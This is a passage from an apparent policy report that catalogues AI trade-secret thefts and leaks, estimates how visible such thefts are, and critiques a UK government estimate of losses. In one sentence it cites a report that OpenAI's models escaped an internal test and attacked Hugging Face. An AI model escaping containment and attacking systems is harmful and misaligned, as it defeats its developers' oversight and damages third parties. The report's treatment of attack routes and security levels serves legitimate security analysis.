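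The defence then asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, and reminded the judge of his own finding that Ding never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going, MLex (2026) reported. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. (Miller put the fine at $2,500 and Business Today at $25,000.)

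For comparison, another Californian engineer, Chenguang Gong, got 46 months in prison for stealing secrets about missile detection, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. He had pleaded guilty to one count.

The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

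The register should list this case as one proved theft and enter the unproved link to a foreign state separately, because a government can be right that somebody stole a secret but wrong about who was behind it.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

Most companies that suspect a former employee of theft sue in civil court, if they go to court at all. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. According to its complaint, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files about Grok, xAI's chatbot, to a personal device. xAI said Li admitted taking files when the company confronted him. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor, but such an order only preserves the status quo while a case continues, so the theft is still classed as alleged.

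A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had been hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it described what xAI's former employees did but didn't identify misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to revise the complaint.

The suit against OpenAI covered files that Li and other former xAI employees allegedly took, so a count of lawsuits would include Li twice. The register should have one entry for Li and another for the other employees, and neither should list OpenAI as a thief.

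Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its competitor Mercor in September 2025 over a former employee who had allegedly kept more than 100 documents. The complaint was mainly about plans for winning and keeping customers. The case is not counted here because such plans, though they can be trade secrets, don't help anyone build a model.

It is also hard to decide which chip cases to count. In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. An assessment of the whole AI supply chain should include at least the TSMC case. A count of thefts from AI developers doesn't need it, but should include Ding's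 case because Google designs chips to train its own models.

Chip smuggling is even less like intellectual property theft, because smugglers break export rules but may not take any of the chip designer's secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentioned charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and the detention of an Nvidia employee by Taiwanese prosecutors.

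### Break-ins

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

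This may be the most useful entry after Ding's. The victim, one of the world's best-known AI companies, knew about the theft, but the public didn't learn of it for more than a year, and only because people talked to a newspaper.

In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American service that generates stories and pictures. Files containing source code and the weights of its image generator soon circulated online. The company confirmed the breach and the loss of source code. Hobbyists later built other image models from the weights.

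In the spring of 2026, Mercor was among the companies affected when attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. An extortion group claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta paused its projects with the company. The worry was that the data included instructions showing how Mercor's clients train their models. It isn't publicly known whether any competitor obtained the instructions, so the entry is provisional.

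Two larger incidents don't qualify. Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023. The company later said they had also reached some of its source code, but it did not say the code concerned AI. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in July 2026 after escaping from an internal test. That was a serious security failure, but nobody seems to have been trying to steal a competitor's secrets.

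### Leaks

A leak makes a secret public, often exposing it to people who would have paid to steal it. Some leaks are also misappropriation, but leaks should be listed separately because some are accidents and the leaker usually isn't trying to give one competitor an advantage.

Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all of them. Meta asked websites to remove the copies. That July, it released the next version, Llama 2, openly, which made the leaked weights much less valuable.

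In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and users found it suspiciously good. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. An update included a file from which readers could reconstruct about half a million lines of code. The company blamed human error in packaging the release. Competitors could study how the tool worked, but the release did not include the weights of the Claude models.

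### The missing case

Governments worry most about a spy or hacker secretly copying the weights of a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it noted other breaches at technology companies, including the one at Microsoft.

That finding may be slightly too strong if taken literally, because the files hackers took from NovelAI included model weights. But NovelAI had adapted its image generator from a model anyone could download, and the generator was far from the frontier. The finding seems right for frontier models, and none of the 2026 incidents described here is a confirmed exception.

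In February 2026, Google's threat analysts wrote that they had not seen state-backed hacking groups directly attack frontier models, though they had stopped frequent attempts to copy models using the models' answers. Google can see a lot of hacking, but the report would not include any attacks its analysts missed.

### What the register looks like

Under these rules there are six entries for theft and three for leaks.

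| Case | What was taken | Route | Time until the public knew | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and weights of an image generator | Hackers | Days | Reported, breach confirmed by the company |
| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Designs of AI chips and data centre software | Employee | Over 21 months | Proved, under appeal |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Design details from a staff forum | Hacker | Over a year | Reported |
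| xAI (Li), 2025 | Files about Grok | Departing employee | Weeks | Alleged |
| xAI (other staff), 2025 | Source code and data centre know-how | Departing employees | Weeks or months | Alleged, first complaint against OpenAI dismissed |
| Mercor, 2026 | Possibly clients' training instructions | Hackers, through a software supplier | About a week | Reported, provisional |
| *Leak:* Meta, 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Someone with access to a copy | Immediately | Reported |
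| *Leak:* Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Customer's employee | Days | Reported, confirmed by the company |
| *Leak:* Anthropic, 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | Packaging mistake | Immediately | Reported, confirmed by the company |

Employees and hackers are responsible for three thefts each, but only the employee cases have reached a court. That is partly because a company knows its employees' names and can usually find them. OpenAI, the victim of one of the hacks, didn't call the FBI.

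The quickest discoveries are the ones where somebody published the files. Ding told nobody, and his copying stayed hidden for 19 months.

All six victims of theft are American. Only one of the six cases involves China, and the judge in that case found no adequate proof that Ding meant to help its government. The alleged destination in both xAI cases was another company in San Francisco. By contrast, American officials and developers attribute nearly all of the large distillation campaigns to Chinese companies. Prosecutors' choices also affect which countries appear. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that the government wouldn't have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

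None of the nine cases has a British victim. Five were already public when Feryal Clark answered Graeme Downie in December 2024: NovelAI, Ding's grand jury indictment, the OpenAI break-in, and the leaks from Meta and Mistral. An official would have had to look abroad to find them. The indictment and the previously hidden break-in had both become news in the nine months before Clark's answer.

The total depends heavily on what an official includes. Only one theft has been proved in court. Adding allegations and reports brings the total to six, or five without Mercor. Counting each distillation campaign separately adds eight more, seven from Anthropic's September report and one from OpenAI's complaint about Moonshot, for a total of 14. Including the three leaks would make it 17.

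Only one of those 17 has survived a trial, and if Ding wins his appeal, the number of proved thefts will fall to zero.

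## Judging what an absence of reported cases shows

None of the thefts from AI developers that the public knew about in December 2024 had a British victim. When Feryal Clark told Parliament that month that the government was not aware of widespread concerns, a reader could easily have concluded that the risk was low. That may have been true, but Clark gave no argument for it. The most natural one goes like this:

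1. If somebody stole something important from an AI developer, the developer would notice.
2. A developer that noticed would report the theft.
3. The report would reach the department responsible for AI, and officials there would recognise what it was.
4. The department has received few such reports, or none.
5. Therefore such thefts are rare, and concern about them should be limited.

If developers noticed every theft and reported it to the right officials, an absence of reports would prove that no theft had occurred. An absence of reports can still be some evidence of this if some thefts go unreported. It would be reassuring if nine thefts in ten led to a report, but would mean very little if only one in ten did.

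Clark's statement is also weak evidence that the department had received no reports. Clark did not give a number, and a department that had received three reports could truthfully have said that it knew of no *widespread* concerns. People can also worry about theft before anything is stolen. For RAND (2024), a long study published in May of how to prevent the theft of model weights, researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. They thanked Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who had both joined the AI Safety Institute, then part of Clark's department, so some people in the department very probably knew that the industry was worried.

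### Would the developer notice?

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and working normally, so the developer can discover the copy only from records or from what the thief does next.

Break-ins often go unrecorded. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins for clients worldwide. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders in its 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but 122 days in espionage cases. The true espionage figure is probably higher, because Mandiant can only measure break-ins that somebody eventually found.

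Only 52% of the victims found the first evidence themselves. An outside body told another 34%, and the attacker told the remaining 14%. A spy or a competitor has good reason to keep quiet, unlike criminals who have to announce themselves to demand a ransom.

A company that discovers an intruder may still not learn what the intruder took. Mandiant found that attackers using one particularly stealthy tool stayed inside for an average of 393 days, while many companies delete their activity logs after 90. Some attackers also erase the logs themselves. The company then knows that somebody was there, but has little evidence of whether they copied the weights or just read some email. (Mandiant's clients aren't a random sample of businesses, and a leading AI developer may watch its systems more closely than most of them do.)

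A theft big enough to matter would sometimes, but not always, show up in its consequences. Users recognised Mistral's leaked model within days because somebody had put it online. But a foreign intelligence service could run a stolen model for years without showing it to anyone. A competitor that stole a training method would use it to improve a different model, and to outsiders the improvement would look like the result of good research.

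### Would the developer tell anybody?

Most British businesses seem not to report breaches outside the organisation. The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) found that 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one externally. Some of those told only their IT supplier. Among the rest, 26% told their bank or card company, 6% told the police, and fewer than 0.5% told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), down from 4% a year earlier.

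Multiplying these figures gives a rough ceiling of 2.4% for the share of the affected businesses that told the police (6% of 40%) and 0.2% for the share that told the NCSC.

The 2.4% reporting rate doesn't show how often an AI developer would report the loss of its best model, because most of the incidents were deceptive emails and the median cost of a business's worst incident was £0. Of the businesses that reported nothing, 72% said the incident wasn't significant enough. Others gave more worrying reasons, with 10% saying they didn't know whom to tell and 5% saying that telling anyone would make no difference. In longer interviews, businesses said they usually reported an incident because they had lost personal data or a lot of money, and the copying of a training method causes neither loss, at least at first.

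Firms have further reasons to stay silent when the stolen property is a trade secret. In *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*, a review for Britain's Intellectual Property Office, Searle (2021) noted that reporting a theft can damage a firm's reputation, and that firms are reluctant to admit even that a secret exists. In a blog post the same year, she added that this admission can tell competitors what a company is working on. She also wrote that companies rarely discuss thefts on the record, even when they are lobbying for stronger laws against theft.

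Searle thinks under-reporting creates a vicious circle. Governments underestimate the problem and spend too little on enforcement, so thieves run less risk of being caught and steal more, while firms go on under-reporting. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Much of the evidence that firms under-report is anecdotal, but in an older survey, covered in eWeek's *Corporate Espionage Easier and Lucrative as Companies Under-Report Breaches*, about 60% of the organisations said they were selective about which breaches they reported. Only 30% reported every breach and loss involving intellectual property.

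Governments also keep attacks secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. Someone in government knew about those attacks but may not have been free to tell the officials who draft answers about AI.

### Would the report reach the right officials?

Even a theft that the victim discovers and reports can be recorded under the wrong category. In July 2025 the science department published a study it had commissioned, Alma Economics' *Economic Impact of Intellectual Property and Knowledge Assets Theft from Cyber Attacks*. Experts told the researchers that British cases are harder to track than American ones because many British cases proceed as breach of contract. Searle had made a similar point about court data four years earlier.

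The government hired Alma Economics to study intellectual property theft. The firm bought access to a commercial database of cyber incidents, but couldn't pick out the thefts because the database had no label for them. The closest category, "Data – Malicious Breach", also covers stolen personal information and data that was merely at risk.

Knowledge of thefts is also scattered. To check its findings, Alma Economics held a workshop with people from the science department, the Home Office, the Intellectual Property Office, the NCSC and the public research funder UKRI. Each of these bodies might hear of different thefts, and the police might hear of others.

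Court records can provide a rough count of trade secret disputes. Searle, Ganglmair and Borghi (2025), in *Trusted Research and Innovation*, used 694 trade secret cases from EU courts between 2017 and 2022 to measure how much knowledge leaks from different industries. They found 18% more leakage in the industries that Britain treats as sensitive for national security, which include AI. But an industry whose firms sue readily will appear to leak more than one whose firms settle, even if both lose the same number of secrets.

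Nicola Searle wrote or co-wrote three of these sources and sat on the expert panel for Alma's study, so an official shouldn't treat the four as independent confirmation of each other. Her involvement doesn't make the evidence wrong, and few other economists study the subject.

### Putting a number on visibility

The *visibility* of theft is the probability that a theft which happened becomes a reported case. It is the product of three probabilities:

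visibility = detection × disclosure × correct recording

Disclosure is the chance that a detected theft is reported, and correct recording is the chance that a reported theft is put in the right category. Suppose half of all thefts are detected, 40% of those are reported, and officials correctly record half of the reports. Visibility is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but none seems absurdly low. For visibility to reach 90% with all three rates equal, each would have to be about 97%.

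Visibility also depends on the kind of theft. It is close to 100% when hackers post a company's files online, but close to zero when a researcher remembers a method and uses it in a new job. Visibility also rises with time. Linwei Ding's indictment, for example, came more than 21 months after he first uploaded Google's files. A lack of reported thefts from last year is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than a lack of reports from five years ago.

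Nobody has measured what share of thefts from AI developers become known. A government could try to estimate it by comparing two independently compiled lists of thefts, such as one from the police and one from a confidential survey, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the police list has 10 thefts, the survey list has 12, and two thefts are on both. The police then knew about two of the survey's 12, or one in six. If they know about one in six thefts generally, their 10 imply a total of about 60. The estimate would be too low if the same obvious cases tended to end up on both lists, and it would leave out any kind of theft that could not be detected by either the police or the survey.

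### How much hearing nothing should change an official's mind

If there were 1,000 countries like Britain, and in 200 of them somebody stole an important secret from an AI developer last year, an official who didn't know whether theirs was one of the 200 should start by putting the probability of a theft there at 20%.

Now suppose that visibility is 10% and nobody files a false report. Of the 200 countries with a theft, 20 have a report and 180 don't. The 800 countries without a theft have no reports either. An official who has heard nothing must be in one of the 980 countries without a report, and a theft happened in 180 of those. The probability of a theft in the official's country has fallen from 20% to 180/980, or about 18%.

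If visibility is 90%, only 20 of the 200 countries with a theft have no report. In total, 820 countries have no report, so the probability that the official's country had a theft falls to about 2.4%. The lack of a report is strong evidence against a theft here, though it was almost worthless in the other case.

The official can start with any probability of theft, convert it to odds, and multiply the odds by one minus the visibility. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25 to 1. At 10% visibility, these become 0.225 to 1, which is again a probability of about 18%.

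An official may also want to know how many thefts could have happened without anyone reporting one. If thefts happen independently, the number of reports in a year follows a Poisson distribution with an average of N × v, where N is the expected number of thefts that year and v is the visibility. The chance of receiving no reports is then e^(−N × v), which falls to 5% when N × v is about 3. The usual 95% upper limit on the expected number of thefts is therefore about 3 divided by the visibility.

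At 50% visibility the limit is 6 thefts, and at 10% it is 30. In the 10% case, if the expected number of thefts were above 30, the chance of receiving no reports would be less than one in twenty. The true number could well be zero, so the limit is not an estimate. It also depends on the thefts being independent. If one well-hidden group committed all of them, the official could receive no reports even if the number were much larger. The absence of reports sets no limit on thefts that nobody would ever detect.

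The numbers in this table are illustrative. The three middle columns give the probability that a theft happened, after a year without reports, for officials who began with different views.

| Visibility | Official who began at 5% | Official who began at 20% | Official who began at 50% | Upper limit on expected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% | 30 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% | 6 |
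| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% | 3.3 |

When visibility is low, the absence of reported cases barely changes the officials' estimates, so their conclusions depend almost entirely on their initial estimates. An official who thought theft unlikely and another who thought it as likely as not will both find the absence compatible with their views, and neither will persuade the other.

### Where a starting estimate can come from

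The experience of other businesses offers one way to estimate how many cases to expect. In the 2024 edition of the breaches survey, half of businesses had identified a breach or attack. Fewer than 1% of those said it had led to a lost or stolen asset, trade secret or intellectual property, according to Alma Economics. At those rates, the 5,862 AI companies that the government counted in Britain that year would include at most 29 victims a year.

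That is a small share of the companies, which supports the officials' view that such losses are rare. But 29 would also be a lot of thefts for the department to know nothing about. The estimate is very rough. It could be too high because it includes stolen laptops, or too low because it leaves out thefts that nobody noticed and assumes that thieves are no more interested in AI companies than in other businesses.

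The other source is an assessment of exposure, which covers who might want a developer's secrets, what they are able to do, and how well the developer could stop them. Analysts can do this without any known thefts, much as a surveyor can judge the flood risk of a house that has never flooded.

Most such assessments of AI developers begin with the 2024 RAND study. It lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion and the recruitment of employees. RAND generally included a method only if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world. It made exceptions for a few new methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for some that several experts vouched for but could not support with public evidence.

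RAND then sorted attackers into five grades by skill and resources, and asked the experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each grade. The researchers revised the scores over several rounds and held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do, but they agreed much less about what states could do. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for criminals and employees but feasible for a capable state.

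Finally, RAND defined five security levels, one for each grade of attacker. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop attackers of that grade:

| Security level | Whom the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
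| 4 | Most routine operations by the leading state-backed groups |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Unlike level 3, level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company at level 2 might keep out most hackers and still be unable to stop an engineer like Ding.

### How well protected the developers are

Outsiders have published several judgements of the security levels AI developers have reached, but no audits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a policy paper from July 2025, stated that no company was meeting level 3. If so, every leading developer was vulnerable to organised criminals and its own staff, as well as to states.

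The companies' plans give some idea of the security they were aiming for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google's safety framework called for about level 2 on RAND's scale for models that could give significant help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For models that could automate AI research, Google recommended level 4, but said the whole industry would have to adopt it together. The evaluation called the wording "generally aligned with" RAND's levels vague. Google said it was following RAND's goals and principles, not its list of concrete measures, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether Google has reached a level.

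Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted a security standard meant to stop most attackers, but the standard did not cover states that set out to target the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised people reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The incident suggests that a developer with a published standard can still lose control of who can use its models, though using a model isn't the same as copying its weights.

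Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to training methods, which are harder to protect than weights, and found 44 ways to obtain them. They thought most frontier developers might already be taking the measures needed at the lower security levels. But their experts rated human routes, such as careless conversations and conference talks, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of this might be impossible without a government's help.

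*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed standard for protecting AI at the highest security level, draws on American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence material and on specifications for blocking stray radio signals. Few technology companies work this way. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded more cautiously that security varies between developers and may be insufficient.

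An official therefore has to rely on outsiders' impressions and companies' own statements. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, better sharing of incident reports second, and ways of auditing developers seventh. Some of the study's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and they disclosed that they could benefit from the recommendations. Another RAND study outlines four ways to improve developers' security, ranging from government-enforced standards to self-regulation with government help.

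### From what is possible to what happens

A critic could object that none of this shows that anybody has stolen anything. Burglars could break into most houses in Britain, but on any given night they break into very few. Security experts think about attacks for a living, and some profit from other people's fear of them. The length of a list of ways to steal a model could by itself make theft seem likely.

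The objection is a good one, and RAND largely accepts it. RAND estimated whether a single operation could succeed, not how often anyone tries, and the experts disagreed even more about frequency than about feasibility. It also assumed that the developer had only level 1 security, so its scores make attacks look easier than they would be against a better-protected one.

To turn feasibility into a probability of theft, an official has to estimate the number of attempts. Suppose each serious attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 10% with two attempts and about 64% with 20. RAND's work can help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not the number of attempts.

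The evidence on attempts is mixed. The motive is obvious, given what stolen weights would save a thief. States also have the capacity, and RAND's fourth level of attacker capability covers countries that can each run more than 100 substantial operations a year. But Google's threat analysts had seen no direct attack on frontier models by state-backed hackers, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights.

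RAND responds that the public record leaves out the best-hidden attacks, so anyone who counts only detected cases will underestimate the number of attacks. That is true, but it can't support a high estimate by itself, because a lack of reported cases doesn't show that thefts are common. A reasonable official could start with an estimate of 5% or 50%, depending on the country, the asset and the attacker. Starting near zero would be hard to defend, because the method used against Google was simple and worked for 19 months.

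### The case for the officials

Clark's officials could defend the answer without claiming that the government would hear about every theft. Departments face far more possible dangers than they can investigate, so it makes sense to begin with those that have known victims. If officials assessed every harm that might be going undetected, they would have no time for the known ones.

The likely victims were also better able than most to protect themselves. An AI developer has lawyers, knows what its secrets are worth, and can sue, as Clark pointed out. Few companies in Britain were training frontier models in 2024, so a theft of frontier weights was more likely to happen in California. The most important of these companies, Google DeepMind, belonged to an American group that had already shown it would go to the FBI.

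Alarm about theft has drawbacks too. Searle and colleagues found that firms which clamp down on leaks also restrict the exchange of ideas and damage their employees' trust, and innovation depends on both. A leak from one British firm to another may help the British economy. The researchers cited a 2023 estimate that British research organisations spend between £9.5 million and £10.8 million a year on staff and tools for complying with research security rules, excluding researchers' own time. False accusations also do harm, and Searle warned that merely being accused of stealing trade secrets can ruin a person's reputation.

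Bengio and colleagues call this kind of choice the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

These are good reasons not to start an expensive programme or impose new rules because of a theoretical worry, but much weaker reasons not to make an assessment, which is all Graeme Downie had asked about. A confidential survey of a few hundred companies would not restrict anyone's research. The remedy in court also helps only a developer that knows about the theft. Although Britain had few frontier developers, it had thousands of smaller AI companies with their own data and methods, and these are less likely to have anyone reading their logs.

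### What an honest answer could have said

British intelligence analysts are trained to keep two judgements apart: how likely something is, and how confident they are in the evidence. A minister could do the same. The evidence in December 2024 would have supported something like this:

> The department has not assessed the effect of IP theft on AI innovation. We have checked with the police, the NCSC and the Intellectual Property Office, and know of no confirmed theft from a British AI developer. But developers have no general duty to report such thefts and may not always detect them, so we have low confidence in any estimate of how common they are. American prosecutors have charged an engineer with stealing AI secrets from Google, and researchers have warned that leading developers need much stronger security to stop a capable state. We will ask British developers in confidence what they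 have lost, and publish a summary within a year.

The minister could have signed this only after officials had made those checks, which might have taken longer than the eight days between Downie's question and Clark's reply. If the intelligence agencies had known of a secret case, the minister would have had to leave out the sentence about confirmed thefts. The minister could then have said, as usual, that the government does not comment on intelligence matters, and still admitted that nobody had made an assessment.

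## Estimating the loss in money

In a study finished for the science department in July 2025, Alma Economics calculated that cyber attacks aimed at IP and "knowledge assets", a broader term that includes unregistered know-how, had cost Britain between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. The department published the study that November, alongside the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The estimate covers private businesses of every kind, from hotels to manufacturers, and has no separate figure for AI. An official would still have to start with it, because the only earlier British estimate the consultants found dates from 2011. The calculation is also short enough to redo by hand. The upper figure probably contains a mistake, and the lower one depends mostly on attacks on 18 companies.

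### How the consultants measured the damage

The researchers needed to know how much a theft reduces the victim's sales and how many businesses suffer one. To measure the effect on sales, they combined a commercial database of cyber incidents with British company accounts for 2014 to 2023. The two sources shared no company identifier, so the researchers matched companies by postcode and the first four characters of the name. They kept only companies that had a complete set of accounts and whose financial year ended on 31 December.

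That left about 3,600 companies, of which 78 had suffered 95 attacks. Eighteen of the attacks hit smaller firms, which the study defined as those with a turnover below £44 million. The other 77 hit 60 large firms.

All 95 cases come from the database's broad "malicious data breach" category, which the study had to use as a proxy for IP theft, so nobody knows how many involved any intellectual property. One of the study's examples is an accommodation and food business, whose attackers were probably more interested in customers' card details than in trade secrets.

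The researchers then estimated this equation:

change in log of sales = β × attack + company effect + year effect + error

"Attack" is 1 in a year when hackers attacked the company and 0 otherwise. The company effect accounts for some companies usually growing faster than others, and the year effect accounts for good and bad years that all companies share. β is then the difference between a company's actual growth in the year of an attack and its expected growth.

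For smaller firms, β was about −0.16, meaning that sales growth fell by about 16 percentage points. A company that would have grown by 5% shrank by about 11%. The study calls this a 16% decline in sales growth, but it is not a relative decline, such as from 10% to 8.4%. Across all firms, growth fell by about 2 points.

The ranges in this table follow from the estimates and significance tests that Alma Economics published for the version of the model with year effects.

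| Companies | Attacks | Estimated change in sales growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | −2 points | −10 to +6 points |
| Large | 77 | −2 points | −9 to +5 points |
| Smaller | 18 | −16 points | −27 to −5 points |

The result for all firms isn't statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The consultants kept it anyway, arguing that it was in the expected direction, that a 2021 paper co-written by Nicola Searle had also found small effects, and that they had too few attacked firms to get a clearer answer. They were right about the sample, but the data are just as compatible with attacks making no difference.

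The result for smaller firms passes the usual test. But the test is unreliable when so few companies were attacked, because one or two that had a bad year for other reasons can change the average a lot. The accommodation and food business was attacked in 2021, and its sales fell by more than 20% that year, but pandemic restrictions also closed British restaurants and hotels for months. The year effect removes only what all companies had in common, and the pandemic hurt hospitality far more than most industries.

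Another weakness is that the sample includes only companies that were still filing accounts in 2023. It excludes any that went bankrupt after a theft, which makes the estimate too low.

Alma Economics also concluded that victims tend to recover within a year, but the evidence is thin. A company whose growth dips for one year and then returns to normal still sells less than it would have without the theft, and it catches up only if it later grows faster than usual. The study estimated such a rebound among smaller firms at 7 or 14 points, depending on the version of the model, but neither estimate was statistically significant. If there was no rebound, a theft in 2020 was still costing its victim money in 2024, so one year's loss understates the total.

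### From 18 attacks to £1 billion

To estimate the cost to the country, the researchers applied these percentages to the whole private sector. British GDP in 2024 was about £2.85 trillion. Private businesses produced 80.9% of it, and smaller firms had 52% of business turnover. On the lower estimate, 0.5% of firms suffered a theft. For smaller firms, the sum is therefore:

£2.85 trillion × 80.9% × 52% × 16% × 0.5% = about £1 billion

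The upper estimate is that 3.8% of firms suffered a theft, which gives a loss of about £7 billion by the same calculation. The published lower and upper figures for smaller firms are £0.9 billion and £7.5 billion, which differ from these results because of rounding. Large firms add £0.1 billion to £0.9 billion, so nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from the estimate for smaller firms, which is based on 18 attacks. Even if exactly 0.5% of firms were affected, the loss to smaller firms would have a statistical range of £0.3 billion to £1.6 billion.

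The calculation also treats the victim's loss as the country's loss. If a British software company loses a customer to another British company, GDP hardly changes. The country is poorer only if the customer goes abroad or stops buying, or if the theft discourages somebody from developing new products. The study didn't try to estimate that last effect.

### The mistake in the upper figure

The whole difference between £1 billion and £8.5 billion comes from the share of firms affected. The consultants took both versions from the government's 2024 survey of cyber breaches:

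| Estimate | Firms attacked | Attacked firms that suffered harm | Share that lost IP | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50% | 13% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Upper | 50% | Left out | 7.7% | 3.8% |

In the lower estimate, 7.7% is the share of *successful* attacks that led to IP theft, but in the upper estimate it is the share of *all* attacked firms that lost IP, which the study also gives as "1 in 13". The figure can't be correct for both. If 7.7% of all attacked firms had lost IP, they would make up more than half of the 13% that suffered any harm. But the study's chart of the survey results shows that IP loss was the least common kind of harm, reported by fewer than 1% of attacked businesses.

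Most likely, somebody rounded "fewer than 1%" up to 1% and divided it by 13%, which gives exactly one in 13, or about 7.7%. That is a reasonable estimate of the share of harmed firms that lost IP, but the upper estimate uses it for every attacked firm, including the large majority that suffered no harm. Using 1% for attacked firms instead lowers the upper estimate to 0.5% of all firms, the same as the lower one.

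The consultants had a sensible reason for wanting an upper figure. Some of the 95 attacks in their sample may have failed, so the 16-point fall may be an average over successes and failures. If so, they would need to multiply it by the share of firms that faced an *attempted* theft of IP, which would be larger than the share that suffered a successful one. But the survey doesn't measure attempted thefts of IP, and 7.7% isn't a substitute for that share.

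According to the study, the true cost was probably closer to the lower figure. DSIT's two accounts of the study, *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) and *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), both leave this out. The first lists the range among its key findings. The second calls the results "indicative only" and warns readers not to add them to a separate KPMG estimate that significant cyber attacks of all kinds cost £14.7 billion a year.

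### Why the lower figure isn't a minimum

The lower figure could be too high, because "fewer than 1%" might mean 0.9% or 0.2%. It could also be too low, because businesses can only report what they noticed. The technical report for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2024* acknowledges this limitation.

The 1% figure represents only about 11 companies, since about 2,200 businesses took part in the 2024 survey and half had been attacked. Chance alone could easily have made that 6 or 19. The Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the survey, *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), found that the department doesn't communicate uncertainty clearly enough and recommended that it state the margin of error plainly.

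Newer data point to a smaller loss. In the 2025/2026 survey, DSIT found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack and that fewer than 0.5% of those, or at most about 0.2% of all businesses, had lost assets, trade secrets or IP. With this share, the consultants' method gives a loss of no more than about £460 million, or 0.016% of GDP. Two economists, Dan Ciuriak and Maria Ptashkina, suggested in 2021 that the cost could be as low as 0.01% of GDP. Alma Economics considered that an underestimate, but with the newer survey the two estimates are close.

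The same survey casts doubt on using one rate for firms of every size. Among large businesses that had identified a breach, 3% reported such a loss. But only 155 large businesses took part, so the 3% represents five companies at most.

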